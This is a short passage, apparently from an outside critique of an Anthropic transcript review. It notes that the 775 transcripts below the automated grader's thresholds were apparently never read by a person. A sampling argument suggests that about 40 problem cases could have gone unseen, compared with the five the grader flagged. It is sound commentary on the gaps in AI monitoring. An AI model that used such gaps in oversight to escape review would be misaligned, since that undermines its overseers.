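A reader can see what this review covered and where it used human judgement. The main omission is that Anthropic doesn't mention anyone reading the 775 transcripts below the thresholds. If a person had read 60 of those at random and found no problems, up to about 5% of the 775 could still have contained one. That is nearly 40 transcripts, far more than the five the grader picked out.
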